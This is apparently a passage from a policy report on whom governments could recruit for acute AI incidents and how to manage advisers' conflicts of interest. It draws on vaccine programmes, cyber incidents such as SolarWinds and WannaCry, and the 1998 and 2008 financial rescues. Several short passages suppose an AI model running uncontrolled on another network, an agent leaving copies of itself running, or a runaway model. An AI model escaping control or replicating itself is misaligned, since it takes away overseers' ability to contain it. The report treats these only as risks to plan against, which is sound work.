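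The public heard little about this until newspapers raised it. The London Economic reported that Bingham had not publicly declared her firm's investments in the two antibody companies. It also repeated a Sunday Times allegation that she had shown government documents to investors at a conference that cost $200 to attend. Bingham dismissed the newspaper criticism as inaccurate. Vallance had a more direct interest. According to *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers*, he held about £600,000 of shares in GSK, which had agreed in July 2020 to supply the government with 60 million doses of a vaccine still in development. The government said he had no part in commercial decisions about vaccines.

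Official reviews praised the taskforce's work. By December 2020 the government had signed contracts for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, or about £11 a dose, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). The auditors judged that the taskforce had worked quickly and effectively. A separate review by Sir Richard Sykes also found that it had acted decisively (Rees, 2020, *Report finds UK Vaccine Taskforce worked “decisively” in fight against COVID-19*). The auditors' verdict deserves more weight because Sykes, whose review the government called independent, was a former chairman of GSK and later chaired the taskforce.

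Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, before any other European country. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett cites a study estimating that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. She singles out the taskforce for praise but also credits decades of earlier research, Britain's network for clinical trials and a flexible medicines regulator, so nobody can say how many of those lives Bingham's recruits saved.

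### Moncef Slaoui and Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was the American programme to develop, make and distribute vaccines. From May 2020 its chief adviser was Moncef Slaoui, an immunologist who had worked at GSK for decades, and a four-star general ran operations. In *Second Request, Employment Status of Moncef Slaoui*, a letter from two campaign groups, Holman and Jorge wrote that Slaoui held about $10 million of GSK shares and was a partner in Medicxi, a biotechnology venture capital firm. He had also sat on Moderna's board. He sold his Moderna shares but refused to sell his GSK shares, which he called "my retirement". In summer 2020 the programme awarded GSK and its partner Sanofi up to $2.1 billion for 100 million doses, its largest award at the time.

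The health department hired Slaoui as a contractor, reportedly for $1, so the ethics laws for federal employees did not require him to sell his shares or disclose their value. The department offered other assurances, which the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2020) described and criticised in a letter. His contract barred him from deciding on grants, contracts or the licensing of products, and he promised to donate any increase in the value of holdings that posed a conflict of interest. Warren and two colleagues objected that the formula for the increase was secret, and that it seemed to ignore gains made after he left, even if his own decisions had caused them.

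The promise was also weak because Slaoui would give up his gains but apparently still bear any losses. He therefore had no reason to help GSK during his service, but he did have a reason to avoid harming it. This may not have mattered much in a programme that was handing out money, but it would matter more in an acute AI incident, because the measures under discussion would mostly lower a developer's share price.

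Slaoui said that he only offered advice. The senators doubted this because he was one of the two people in charge. A press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren, Blumenthal, Jayapal, and Porter Press Vaccine Czar Dr. Moncef Slaoui* (2020), cited a newspaper interview in which he had described himself as a decision-maker. Both accounts could be right under Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Officials kept the formal authority to sign contracts, but a chief adviser who understood vaccines far better than they did would have had much of the real authority.

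No official review determined whether his interests had affected an award. When Holman and Jorge asked the health department's inspector general to rule on his employment status, the office first replied that he would probably serve too long to qualify as a special government employee. It later said it had no power to reclassify him. Government Executive's *Democrats Ask Watchdog to Review Hiring of ‘Operation Warp Speed’ Chief Scientist* (2020) reports that lawmakers also asked another watchdog to examine his hiring, and quotes the department's defence that he met its "robust" ethical standards.

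Slaoui's potential gain from the GSK contract was probably smaller than the criticism suggested. GSK was worth roughly $100 billion in 2020, so $10 million of shares was about 0.01% of the company. Even if the whole $2.1 billion had been profit for GSK, with none going to Sanofi, his share would have been about $210,000. An engineer with $10 million of shares in an AI developer could have much more at stake, because such companies depend on a few models. If an order to withdraw a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the engineer would lose $1 million.

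Warp Speed backed six vaccines, and American regulators authorised two of them, from Pfizer and Moderna, within about seven months of the programme's launch. The programme fell well short of its target of 300 million doses by January 2021, and the first vaccinations went more slowly than officials had promised. Weak results in older people delayed the GSK and Sanofi vaccine, which never reached the American public. This outcome doesn't prove that Slaoui was impartial when the programme chose that vaccine, but his GSK shares could not affect whether it worked.

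### Why industry experience helped with vaccines

Someone who has built drug companies knows which factories have spare capacity, which technologies can be scaled up and what terms a supplier will accept. A civil servant would need months to learn this. The recruits' interests mostly matched the state's, because both wanted several working vaccines as soon as possible. Their interests diverged over prices and the choice of companies, but the government could require an official to approve the contract. Both governments also paid for vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. Companies liked this policy, but it cost little compared with another month of lockdown.

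The vaccines also had to pass trials that no recruit controlled. Tens of thousands of volunteers took part, and regulators examined the results before authorising any vaccine. A recruit who favoured a poor vaccine might have wasted public money, but the trials would probably have exposed the mistake within months. Governments have no comparable test for a developer's assurance that it has shut down every copy of a model.

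Business contacts did not help in every part of the pandemic response. Britain also bought protective equipment very quickly, much of it from companies that approached the government with offers. The National Audit Office's *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that officials had not properly documented how they handled potential conflicts of interest in some contracts. The system wasted billions of pounds, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026). Unlike the Vaccine Taskforce, officials buying protective equipment often had no one on their side who knew the industry when they dealt with experienced sellers.

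Industry experience mattered less for treatments. A patient group told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the British treatments programme was slower and more bureaucratic than the one for vaccines. Yet the drug Hallett calls arguably the most important treatment of the pandemic was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that had been in use for decades. A publicly funded trial, run by university researchers in ordinary hospitals, showed that it worked. No company stood to make much money from the discovery, so it would have been unwise to leave the work to industry.

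The pandemic's closest parallel to withdrawing an AI model came in April 2021, when evidence linked the AstraZeneca vaccine to rare blood clots. Britain's medicines regulator reviewed the cases, and an independent committee advised offering adults under 30 a different vaccine. The government did not have to ask AstraZeneca's staff or drug industry recruits whether the vaccine was safe enough. For AI, this suggests using industry recruits to find computing power, build defences or patch software, but asking people outside the industry whether to withdraw a model.

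### How far the comparison holds

Most of the scientists who advised on COVID-19 worked for universities or public bodies, so they had little to gain from a particular policy. No company owned the virus, and after Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence in January 2020, laboratories around the world could study it without anyone's permission. Independent experts might have to wait for a developer to give them access to an unreleased AI model. Even if a government assembled an AI version of SAGE in a day, it might find that none of the members had seen the model.

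The pandemic advisers also had a large public literature on related viruses, though this helped less at the start than it might seem. The UK government's *Chapter 3* says the initial response to any major epidemic "depends on sparse information". But outsiders soon caught up, and by March 2020 several university groups could model the epidemic and criticise each other's work. In an AI incident, outsiders could do this only if the government had secured the logs and shared them.

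The other large difference is that an AI response team might have a single night, whereas officials had months during the Vaccine Taskforce's first year to recruit people, check their interests and correct mistakes. Hallett's 2026 statement recommends a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations for the next pandemic, even though recruiting from scratch largely worked in 2020. The case for a standing panel is stronger for AI, because the response could be over before anyone new was hired.

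Several of the British lessons apply whatever the threat. Ministers should tell advisers which options are open and say publicly that ministers made the decision. They need advice about the downsides of a measure as well as the danger it is meant to reduce. Governments can also look beyond the first experts who come to mind, provided they do so before an emergency.

Governments would need to examine conflicts of interest before an AI incident and decide which tasks each person could do despite them. Bingham could step back from her firm because her work lasted months, but a developer's engineer called in at midnight would not have time to do the same.

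## Evidence from cyber incidents: public response teams and private responders

Cyber responders have had far more practice than pandemic advisers at responding within hours, and they routinely depend on private companies for evidence and repairs. Their first large test came on 2 November 1988, when a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself across the early internet. The Morris worm infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 connected computers within a day, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024). The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, learned of it when people around the country phoned, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015).

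Nobody was in charge of the response to the Morris worm. Researchers at several universities captured copies and analyzed them, and programmers at Berkeley posted a first patch by the next morning. The companies that sold the affected software were slower, and several had still not supplied patches almost a month later, according to Make Tech Easier, a technology news site. Morris, who wrote the worm, had a friend post an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the message reached most people too late, partly because administrators had disconnected machines that would have passed it on.

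More than 75 researchers and administrators met six days after the 1988 Morris worm outbreak and agreed that the network needed one place to report problems and collect solutions. DARPA then paid for the first computer emergency response team, which was based at Carnegie Mellon University and could not order anyone to act. A university was a sensible home for the team because software companies could report flaws in their products there without telling a competitor.

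Most countries now have a national team for responding to cyber incidents, which usually shares the work with private companies. The national team collects reports, warns other likely victims and coordinates the announcement of newly found flaws. The company that made the software writes the patch. A private response firm such as Mandiant, working under contract to the victim, finds the intruder in the victim's network and removes them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assesses response firms and publishes a list of those that meet its standards, so victims don't have to judge a firm's competence in the middle of an attack. Governments could do the same for firms that respond to AI incidents, but if a developer hired one, the government would still need its own advisers because the firm would be working for the developer.

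### Who leads the American response

In July 2016, the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41, assigned a lead agency to each of three lines of effort in the US response to serious cyber incidents. The draft national plan for cyber incidents includes the same three. The FBI, acting for the Justice Department, leads threat response, which means pursuing whoever is responsible. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads asset response, which means helping victims and others at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

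For a significant incident, the agencies form a Unified Coordination Group, which can also include companies, state governments and foreign partners. Any two of the agencies that regularly deal with such incidents can request one. The group coordinates the agencies' work but does not command them, and each agency keeps its own powers and staff.

Parts of this scheme would suit an acute AI incident. The directive covers events that "actually or imminently" endanger computer systems, so officials need not wait for damage, and it doesn't require a human attacker. A model running uncontrolled on somebody else's network could qualify. But under the directive, responders should generally let the affected organisation decide when to notify other companies and the public, which is considerate to the victim of a hack but would be unwise if the organisation were a developer whose own model had caused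 the harm.

The arrangement may also change. PYMNTS reported that the Trump administration planned to review and possibly revise the directive alongside a new cyber strategy.

### SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange

Russia's foreign intelligence service had access to the networks of SolarWinds, a Texas software company, from as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program that many federal agencies used to manage their networks. In May 2020, the Justice Department noticed unusual traffic from a server running Orion but did not grasp its significance, Wired reported in 2023. The security firm FireEye discovered the campaign in late 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network, after its staff questioned why an employee's account had a second phone registered to it.

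FireEye published its findings about Orion on 13 December 2020. CISA told civilian agencies the same day to disconnect the software, and within three days the government had announced a Unified Coordination Group. Meanwhile, FireEye, Microsoft and the web company GoDaddy took control of an internet address that the malicious code contacted and used it to shut down many copies of the code. Private companies had detected the attack and done most of the early diagnosis and part of the containment. The government added the authority to give orders, which the companies lacked, but CISA's orders applied only to federal agencies and not to most of the roughly 18,000 organisations that had downloaded the updates.

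FireEye disclosed a break-in that it could have kept quiet about, even though being hacked was embarrassing for a security company. But the announcement also advertised its skill in discovering the breach, and the flaw was in another company's product. A developer that found its own model misbehaving would have less to gain from disclosing it, so governments cannot count on the same openness.

The government brought companies in more closely a few months later, when Microsoft reported that attackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email software. GAO found that the coordination group for that incident included several private partners and that working with them made the response more efficient. The White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021), which announced the end of both groups' emergency work, recommended involving companies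 at executive and tactical levels in future. Microsoft had supplied a tool that let victims protect their servers with one click. The Exchange response is a useful precedent for giving the maker of a faulty system an operational role without putting it in charge.

SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* reports that industry also helped officials quickly establish how far the SolarWinds campaign had spread. More outside experts would not have solved two other problems. Federal agencies had more trouble exchanging information with each other, which GAO describes as often slow and difficult, and some had not kept the data that investigators needed.

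### Contacts made before the emergency

CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021 so that officials and companies would already be in contact when an attack happened. Its first members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, FireEye and CrowdStrike. Members plan together and exchange information about threats. When researchers found a severe flaw in the widely used Log4j software that December, members could compare findings in existing online channels. The collaborative has since worked with AI companies, including on tabletop exercises. Membership is voluntary and gives CISA no power to demand a company's logs.

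A network of contacts depends on the people who maintain it. About 1,000 workers had left CISA by September 2026 (Starks 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). A month later, the agency promised to deepen its partnerships (Geller 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*), but it had had no permanent director since January 2025 and was not on the White House AI task force. Building a separate set of AI contacts while the existing ones deteriorate would be wasteful, particularly since many of the same companies would be involved.

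Britain brings industry staff into government through the National Cyber Security Centre's Industry 100 scheme, which began in 2017. Companies lend employees to the centre, usually part-time, and continue to pay them. The employees need security clearance. The centre gets current knowledge of industry without paying industry salaries, and both sides learn whom to call.

A secondee's tie to an employer does little harm when a bank employee helps write advice on fraud. It would be more serious if a developer's employee heard how officials planned to respond to a failure of that developer's model. In an AI version of the scheme, secondees from developers could help with training, planning and exercises, with a rule agreed in advance that they would not advise on incidents involving their own employer. The government could still ask them to explain how a system worked, as long as someone else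 advised on the response.

### WannaCry and the researcher in Devon

On Friday 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware began locking files on computers around the world and demanding payment to release them. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and thousands of patients had appointments cancelled. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

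NHS England declared a major incident that afternoon and used its ordinary emergency procedures to direct patients to hospitals that could treat them. The health department had written a plan for cyberattacks, but local organisations had not rehearsed it. The National Audit Office later found that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response, and that hospitals reported the attack to several different bodies, including the police. Some hospitals had switched off their email as a precaution, so staff used phones and WhatsApp. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had opened only the previous October, issued technical advice and supported the affected organisations, while hospitals' own IT staff did most of the repairs.

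Someone outside these bodies found the way to stop the worm. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old who worked for a small American security firm from his home in Devon, obtained a copy of the malware and saw that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address for about $10, as he usually did to track infections, without knowing that this would stop WannaCry from spreading from any new machine that could reach the address. He later worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, which published his account.

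Three months later the FBI arrested Hutchins over banking malware he had helped create when he was younger, and he eventually pleaded guilty. A government drawing up an emergency roster in early 2017 would probably not have considered him, and he might have failed its vetting if it had. He could help because anyone with the right skills could obtain a copy of WannaCry and study it. Governments cannot rely on such help from outsiders, and they have no chance of getting it when only one company holds the evidence.

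### When Microsoft held the evidence

A 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's online email service is a closer parallel to an AI incident, because the service ran on the company's own computers. Chinese hackers read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes in unusual detail how governments tried to respond.

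The State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice the intrusion. On 15 and 16 June, its analysts saw unusual access to its mailboxes. They had written their own alert, which relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft initially assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised somebody's device. The company took ten days to discover that they were using one of its own signing keys to forge digital passes that could open almost any account on the service.

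Microsoft's early advice led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to suspect, wrongly, that the hackers were stealing the passes from victims' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads. The centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many devices as it could. Nothing suggests that Microsoft meant to mislead anyone, but British officials had little means of checking the advice because the British victims did not have the premium logs either.

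CISA could only partly recreate the attack because it did not have the stolen key, but it established that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the premium log, so other agencies knew what to look for. Microsoft had put off contacting CISA until it was surer of the facts, and CISA eventually approached the company. Investigators at the Commerce Department could not see what had happened before Microsoft switched on the extra logging, because nobody had kept the data. The FBI told the board that Microsoft was critically important to its understanding of the intrusion.

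Officials obtained valuable evidence from another source, an American hosting company that had rented a server to the hackers. They used a legal order to get a copy of the server's disk on 21 June, five days after the State Department contacted Microsoft. Investigators would also want a disk copy if an AI model were running on rented computers, but the model could have moved several times in five days.

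By early July Microsoft had revoked the key and repaired the flaw that made it so powerful. Only Microsoft could have done either. The company investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, and in September it published a blog post giving a probable cause. It told the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until the following March, after the board had asked repeatedly. Microsoft had much stronger reasons to shut the hackers out than to tell its customers that it still didn't know how they had got in. A government could reasonably trust a developer in the same position to make the repair, while asking someone else to check its account of the cause.

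### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to provide such a check. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, after SolarWinds, and modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. It studied major incidents afterwards and made recommendations, but had no role during an emergency. Such recommendations can be as useful as help during the emergency, since the next incident often exploits the same weaknesses.

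About half the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board were senior cyber officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and the rest came mainly from industry. According to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), private members served in a personal capacity, disclosed their finances and followed federal ethics rules. They had to step aside from reviews involving their employer's or a competitor's products, and career ethics lawyers approved each decision.

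Four board members recused themselves from the Microsoft review, including the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, who led security engineering at Google, a direct competitor. The board's chair, Robert Silvers, explained the recusals in an interview, *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024). Dmitri Alperovitch, who replaced Adkins, had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft competitor, but had left it in 2020. The ethics lawyers found no conflict among the 12 remaining members. Eight of those 12 were officials, some from agencies that had taken part in the response, so the recusals dealt with commercial interests more thoroughly than with the government's interest in how its own work looked.

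The board interviewed Microsoft's cloud competitors, including Google, Amazon and Oracle, about their security and found that some had controls that Microsoft lacked. Staff at rival AI developers could similarly describe what is normal or feasible at their own companies, while others judge the company under investigation.

The board's report concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft and the company's inadequate security culture. This is good evidence that a body with industry members can criticise a powerful company. Microsoft cooperated fully even though the board could not compel evidence. Its chief executive later told staff to put security first and tied senior executives' pay to it. But Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the government, so it had reason to keep the government's confidence. An AI developer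 with fewer public contracts might be less cooperative.

#### Objections to its independence

Critics thought the board was still too close to the people it investigated. In testimony to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (*The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024), the security executive Tarah Wheeler said that if air crash investigations worked the same way, Boeing's chief pilot and an airline's chief revenue officer would conduct them. She wanted full-time investigators with the power to compel evidence, but she opposed giving that power to the existing board because members from industry might seem to be using it against competitors. The Biden administration had proposed a compromise in which only the federal members could vote to issue a subpoena.

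Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, accepted that both government and industry had conflicts of interest, but argued that a board with no possible conflicts would know so little about the systems that its work would be "nearly meaningless". He suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who had to step aside. This answers much of Wheeler's objection and would suit AI even better, because there are fewer AI experts to spare. For this to work during an emergency, however, the substitutes would have to be on call.

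The board also relied on the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of CISA to assign its cases. Biden's order had called for it to begin with SolarWinds, but officials gave it the Log4j flaw instead. A board that depends on officials for its cases may never examine an incident that embarrasses them, even if it carefully manages its members' financial conflicts of interest.

#### Its dismissal and possible successors

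In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed all the board's members, saying it wanted to cut costs. This ended their investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Four Democratic senators asked for the board's return, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. Andrew Garbarino, a leading House Republican on cybersecurity, wanted a review of its structure first and said it had no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. Some members recused themselves from the Microsoft review, so his claim goes too far, but the same department appointed the members and ruled on their conflicts.

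The US Cyber Safety Review Board still had no members in November 2026, when outages struck Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency within six days. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) found that the organisations were largely investigating themselves. The aviation agency was working with the contractor that had been installing equipment at one of the sites where its outage began. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, argued in *Quo iisti CSRB?* (2026) that the organisations' own explanations might be accurate but invited scepticism.

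Two bills would create a successor that also covers AI. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create an independent board with subpoena power (Johnson 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan House bill would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January 2027.

### The CrowdStrike outage

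On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not stay running long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to go to each one and delete a file.

Governments had to rely on CrowdStrike even though it was at fault, because nobody else could stop the faulty update at its source or supply a reliable replacement. Others could do much of the remaining work once they had instructions. Microsoft released a recovery tool, CISA passed on the guidance, and customers' own staff repaired the machines.

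The company's conflict of interest did little harm at this stage. Every hour of disruption hurt its reputation, and anyone could see whether a check-in desk was working again, so CrowdStrike had nothing to gain by declaring the problem over too soon. Its interests later diverged from its customers' over who should pay for the losses. CrowdStrike published its own analysis of the cause in August and hired two outside firms to review its software, while Delta Air Lines sued it over losses the airline put at about $500 million.

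An AI developer could probably withdraw a model as quickly as CrowdStrike withdrew its update, but a hospital could not tell on its own whether an AI agent had left a copy of itself running elsewhere.

### What outsiders could inspect

Outsiders solved the Morris worm and WannaCry because the malicious program arrived on their own computers. FireEye could find the hidden code in Orion because SolarWinds had sent the software to its customers. With most leading AI models, customers receive only the outputs. The developer keeps the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. It usually also keeps the most complete logs, and sometimes the tools through which the model acts. The Microsoft intrusion is therefore a better guide than WannaCry to how much a government could find out by itself about an AI incident.

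Some models are exceptions, because their developers publish the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Even then, investigators would learn less from a copy of the model than from a copy of a worm. Researchers needed eight days to produce a full, readable version of the Morris worm's code, but they could then see what each part did. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights this way. Investigators would have to run the model and watch what it did, and it might behave differently without the instructions, tools and permissions it had during the incident.

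Governments could narrow this gap before an incident. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies keep adequate security logs by default and give customers free access to them. A similar rule for AI agents would let a hospital or bank detect problems itself, as the State Department did, and would give officials evidence that had not gone through the developer first. Testing institutes could also arrange to keep access to the models they have examined, so they could try to reproduce a reported failure overnight.

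AI incidents most resemble cyber incidents when the AI model is mainly a new tool for breaking into computers, as in the AI-enabled attacks of 2026. Existing cyber teams can disconnect machines, change passwords and patch software without knowing how the model works. They would still need the model's developer to tell them whether other copies were attacking someone else.

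## Evidence from financial crises: officials, bankers and hired firms

Financial officials know far more than cyber responders about the companies they may have to deal with in an emergency. They examine banks year-round, and central banks can lend large sums overnight. Even so, American officials relied heavily on bankers and hired firms in 1998 and 2008.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment partnership for wealthy clients. It borrowed heavily to bet on small differences between interest rates. When Russia defaulted in August 1998, markets around the world moved against the fund at once, and by the end of the month it had lost 52% of its value since the start of the year. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York is the part of the US central bank that deals most closely with Wall Street. Its president at the time, McDonough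 (1998), described what happened next in testimony to Congress.

The New York Fed had no regulatory authority over the fund and learned of the trouble partly because the fund's partners phoned. On Sunday 20 September, a team from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited the fund's offices and found that its positions were much larger than other firms had imagined. McDonough feared that if the fund defaulted, its more than 75 trading partners would all sell at once and some markets would stop working for a day or more.

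On Tuesday morning the New York Fed brought in Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, which it thought knew the most about Long-Term Capital Management. UBS soon joined them. The banks sent teams to see whether they could take over the fund's holdings directly, but concluded that they could not. Another team worked out how a group of firms could put in new money. Nobody from the New York Fed joined these teams or negotiated the terms. By Wednesday evening 14 firms had agreed to pay, and they put in $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999).

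The New York Fed provided a meeting place, a credible account of the danger and the standing to bring competitors together. The banks knew what the positions were worth, whether anyone could absorb them and how much each firm would pay. Officials could not have worked out any of this in three days. Greenspan (1998), in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, told Congress that the Fed's only aim was to make an orderly outcome more likely. Many people criticised the Fed's involvement even though no public money went in.

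The arrangement worked largely because the firms that paid also stood to lose from a collapse. McDonough thought the fund's trading partners might lose several billion dollars, which is about what the rescue cost. But the firms' interests were not identical. On Wednesday morning McDonough suspended the talks for about two hours because another group of investors, including Goldman Sachs, had offered to buy the fund's portfolio. Goldman had also been helping to design the joint rescue.

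A government could convene cloud providers and rival developers in the same way, for instance to have them search their machines for copies of a runaway model. They would probably agree readily, since a search takes little effort and protects everyone. Persuading developers to withdraw similar models of their own would be harder, because leaving those models running might mostly harm other people.

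### Who decided in 2008

The Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the New York Fed made most of the American decisions in the 2008 crisis. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let the Board authorise emergency loans to almost any business, provided the loans were secured to the lending Reserve Bank's satisfaction. The Board used this power for the investment bank Bear Stearns in March and for the insurer AIG in September, and told the New York Fed to do most of the work. Emergency lending peaked at more than $1 trillion, according to GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011), an audit that Congress ordered after the crisis.

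The Treasury had little money for rescues until 3 October, when Congress gave it a $700 billion programme. It then had wide discretion over which banks received capital. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) notes that few people understood the Treasury's criteria, and that the bank National City sold itself to a competitor after learning that the Treasury might reject its application. The terms were generous to banks. An earlier version of the paper cites a Bloomberg estimate that the government received rights to buy shares worth $13.8 billion, when the terms Warren Buffett had obtained from Goldman Sachs would have brought it $130.8 billion. The Treasury offered these terms because it wanted healthy banks to take part, so that accepting help would not mark a bank as weak.

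How much officials knew about a company depended on who had been supervising it. The Fed's examiners knew the large commercial banks, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the big investment banks. State insurance regulators and a small federal agency for savings banks supervised AIG. The Fed was therefore lending to companies it had never supervised.

The Reserve Banks paid outside firms $659.4 million from 2008 to 2010. GAO found that more than three-quarters of it went on programmes to rescue single companies, because the Reserve Banks lacked the expertise to value those companies' assets. They hired one firm or none for emergency loans that resembled their ordinary lending. In an AI incident, governments would probably also rely more on outside firms for measures aimed at a single system than for broad measures.

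### Henry Paulson and Goldman Sachs

Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, had run Goldman Sachs until 2006. When he joined the government, he sold his shares and agreed not to take part in matters involving the bank. On 16 September 2008 the government announced an $85 billion loan to AIG. Through the rescue, Goldman eventually received about $13 billion that AIG owed it. On the afternoon of 17 September, the White House counsel and the Treasury issued waivers that allowed Paulson to deal with his old firm, according to a New York Times report quoted by Naked Capitalism (2014).

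By then Paulson had spoken to Lloyd Blankfein, his successor at Goldman, 26 times, including twice on the morning of the waivers (Talking Points Memo, *Interesting Reading*). The Daily Beast reported that they spoke about two dozen times in the week of AIG's rescue, while Paulson spoke to Morgan Stanley's chief executive 12 times and Merrill Lynch's three times. There is no public record of what they discussed, so the calls do not show that he favoured Goldman.

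The case for the waiver was strong. Lehman Brothers had just failed, and a spokeswoman said officials feared that Morgan Stanley and then Goldman would be next, according to Shine's *Paulson caught in controversy over conversations with Goldman CEO*. A Treasury secretary who could not discuss Goldman would have been of limited use that week. Paulson told Congress it would have been wrong to recuse himself, according to Channel 4's *Paulson and Goldman Sachs*.

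The waiver's timing is harder to defend. The government had known about Paulson's ties since 2006, and Bear Stearns's collapse in March 2008 had shown that a large investment bank could fail within days. Lawyers could have drafted a waiver that summer with conditions, such as having another official join every call and take notes. Instead, they wrote it during the panic, a day after the AIG decision.

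Paulson also kept his friendships and outlook when he sold his shares. City Ethics, a website on government ethics, suggests that he would naturally talk most to the banker he respected most or felt most comfortable with, who ran his former firm.

### Shares at the New York Fed

The New York Fed barred its staff from owning shares in banks, the companies it normally dealt with. Its code of conduct did not specifically bar shares in AIG or General Electric, which both received emergency help. Federal law still prohibited employees from working on matters that affected their own investments, unless they had a waiver.

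On 19 September 2008, three days after the Board authorised the AIG loan, the New York Fed's president granted a waiver to a senior official who held investments in AIG and another company. According to GAO, the waiver was granted because the official's work was critical, the two investments made up less than 5% of the official's financial holdings, and the AIG stake was very small. The official could advise, but the president would make the final decisions.

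The ethics office also worried that selling the investments might break securities law, because the official now had inside information. An engineer who held shares in an AI developer could face the same problem as soon as they saw an incident's logs, which makes it more important to sell beforehand.

Other staff made 12 disclosures of investments that the emergency programmes might affect, and the New York Fed required a sale in four cases. GAO did not judge whether individual waivers were justified, but it warned that a crisis may leave no time to review a conflict of interest properly before somebody has to decide.

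The conflicts extended to the New York Fed's board. Its chairman, Stephen Friedman, was also a director of Goldman Sachs and owned many of its shares. He became technically ineligible for his post on 21 September, when Goldman became a bank holding company, but he stayed on and bought more shares. In a statement published by the House Oversight Committee (2012), he said he had disclosed the purchases promptly and that the New York Fed's general counsel had found no breach of the rules.

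GAO found that board members took no direct part in approving loans, and Lehman failed even though its chief executive had sat on the same board. But many institutions with links to Reserve Bank directors used the emergency programmes, and GAO warned in a later report that this could create the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to Fox Business' *Regional Feds urged to avoid conflicts of interest*.

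### BlackRock and other hired firms

The New York Fed hired BlackRock, a large asset manager, to manage the assets it had financed when it rescued Bear Stearns and AIG. BlackRock earned $181.8 million for valuing and selling securities and negotiating with the firms on the other side of the contracts. It won the AIG work without competition because it had already valued those assets for AIG. This saved time, but it meant the New York Fed's adviser had recently worked for AIG, the borrower. BlackRock also managed similar assets for other clients, who might have profited from knowing what the New York Fed planned to sell.

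The New York Fed relied mainly on contracts to control conflicts of interest at the firms it hired. It could require a firm to separate the staff working on its programmes from their colleagues, monitor their email, restrict their personal trading and report any new conflicts. Sometimes a Reserve Bank excluded a firm. The Richmond Fed did not consider BlackRock for work on Bank of America, because the bank owned a large stake in BlackRock.

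Checks on whether firms kept to these terms worked less well. In December 2008 the New York Fed asked 13 firms to disclose their conflicts of interest, and only five replied in writing. One of the five said it knew of none, but a company in the same group began borrowing that month from a programme the firm was helping to run. The New York Fed's ethics officer found out two years later, from a public list of borrowers. The accounting firm KPMG did not inspect some contractors until 12 to 14 months into their contracts. GAO identified no case in which a conflict had compromised the programmes' goals, but inspections that late could easily have missed one.

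Hiring firms without competition was sometimes sensible. The New York Fed chose the investment manager PIMCO one day after announcing a programme to buy companies' short-term debt, and PIMCO began work three weeks before it signed the final contract. But eight of the ten largest contracts were awarded without competition, and some could have lasted ten years. For an AI incident, a government could hire the first suitable firm for a few weeks and hold a competition for any work lasting longer.

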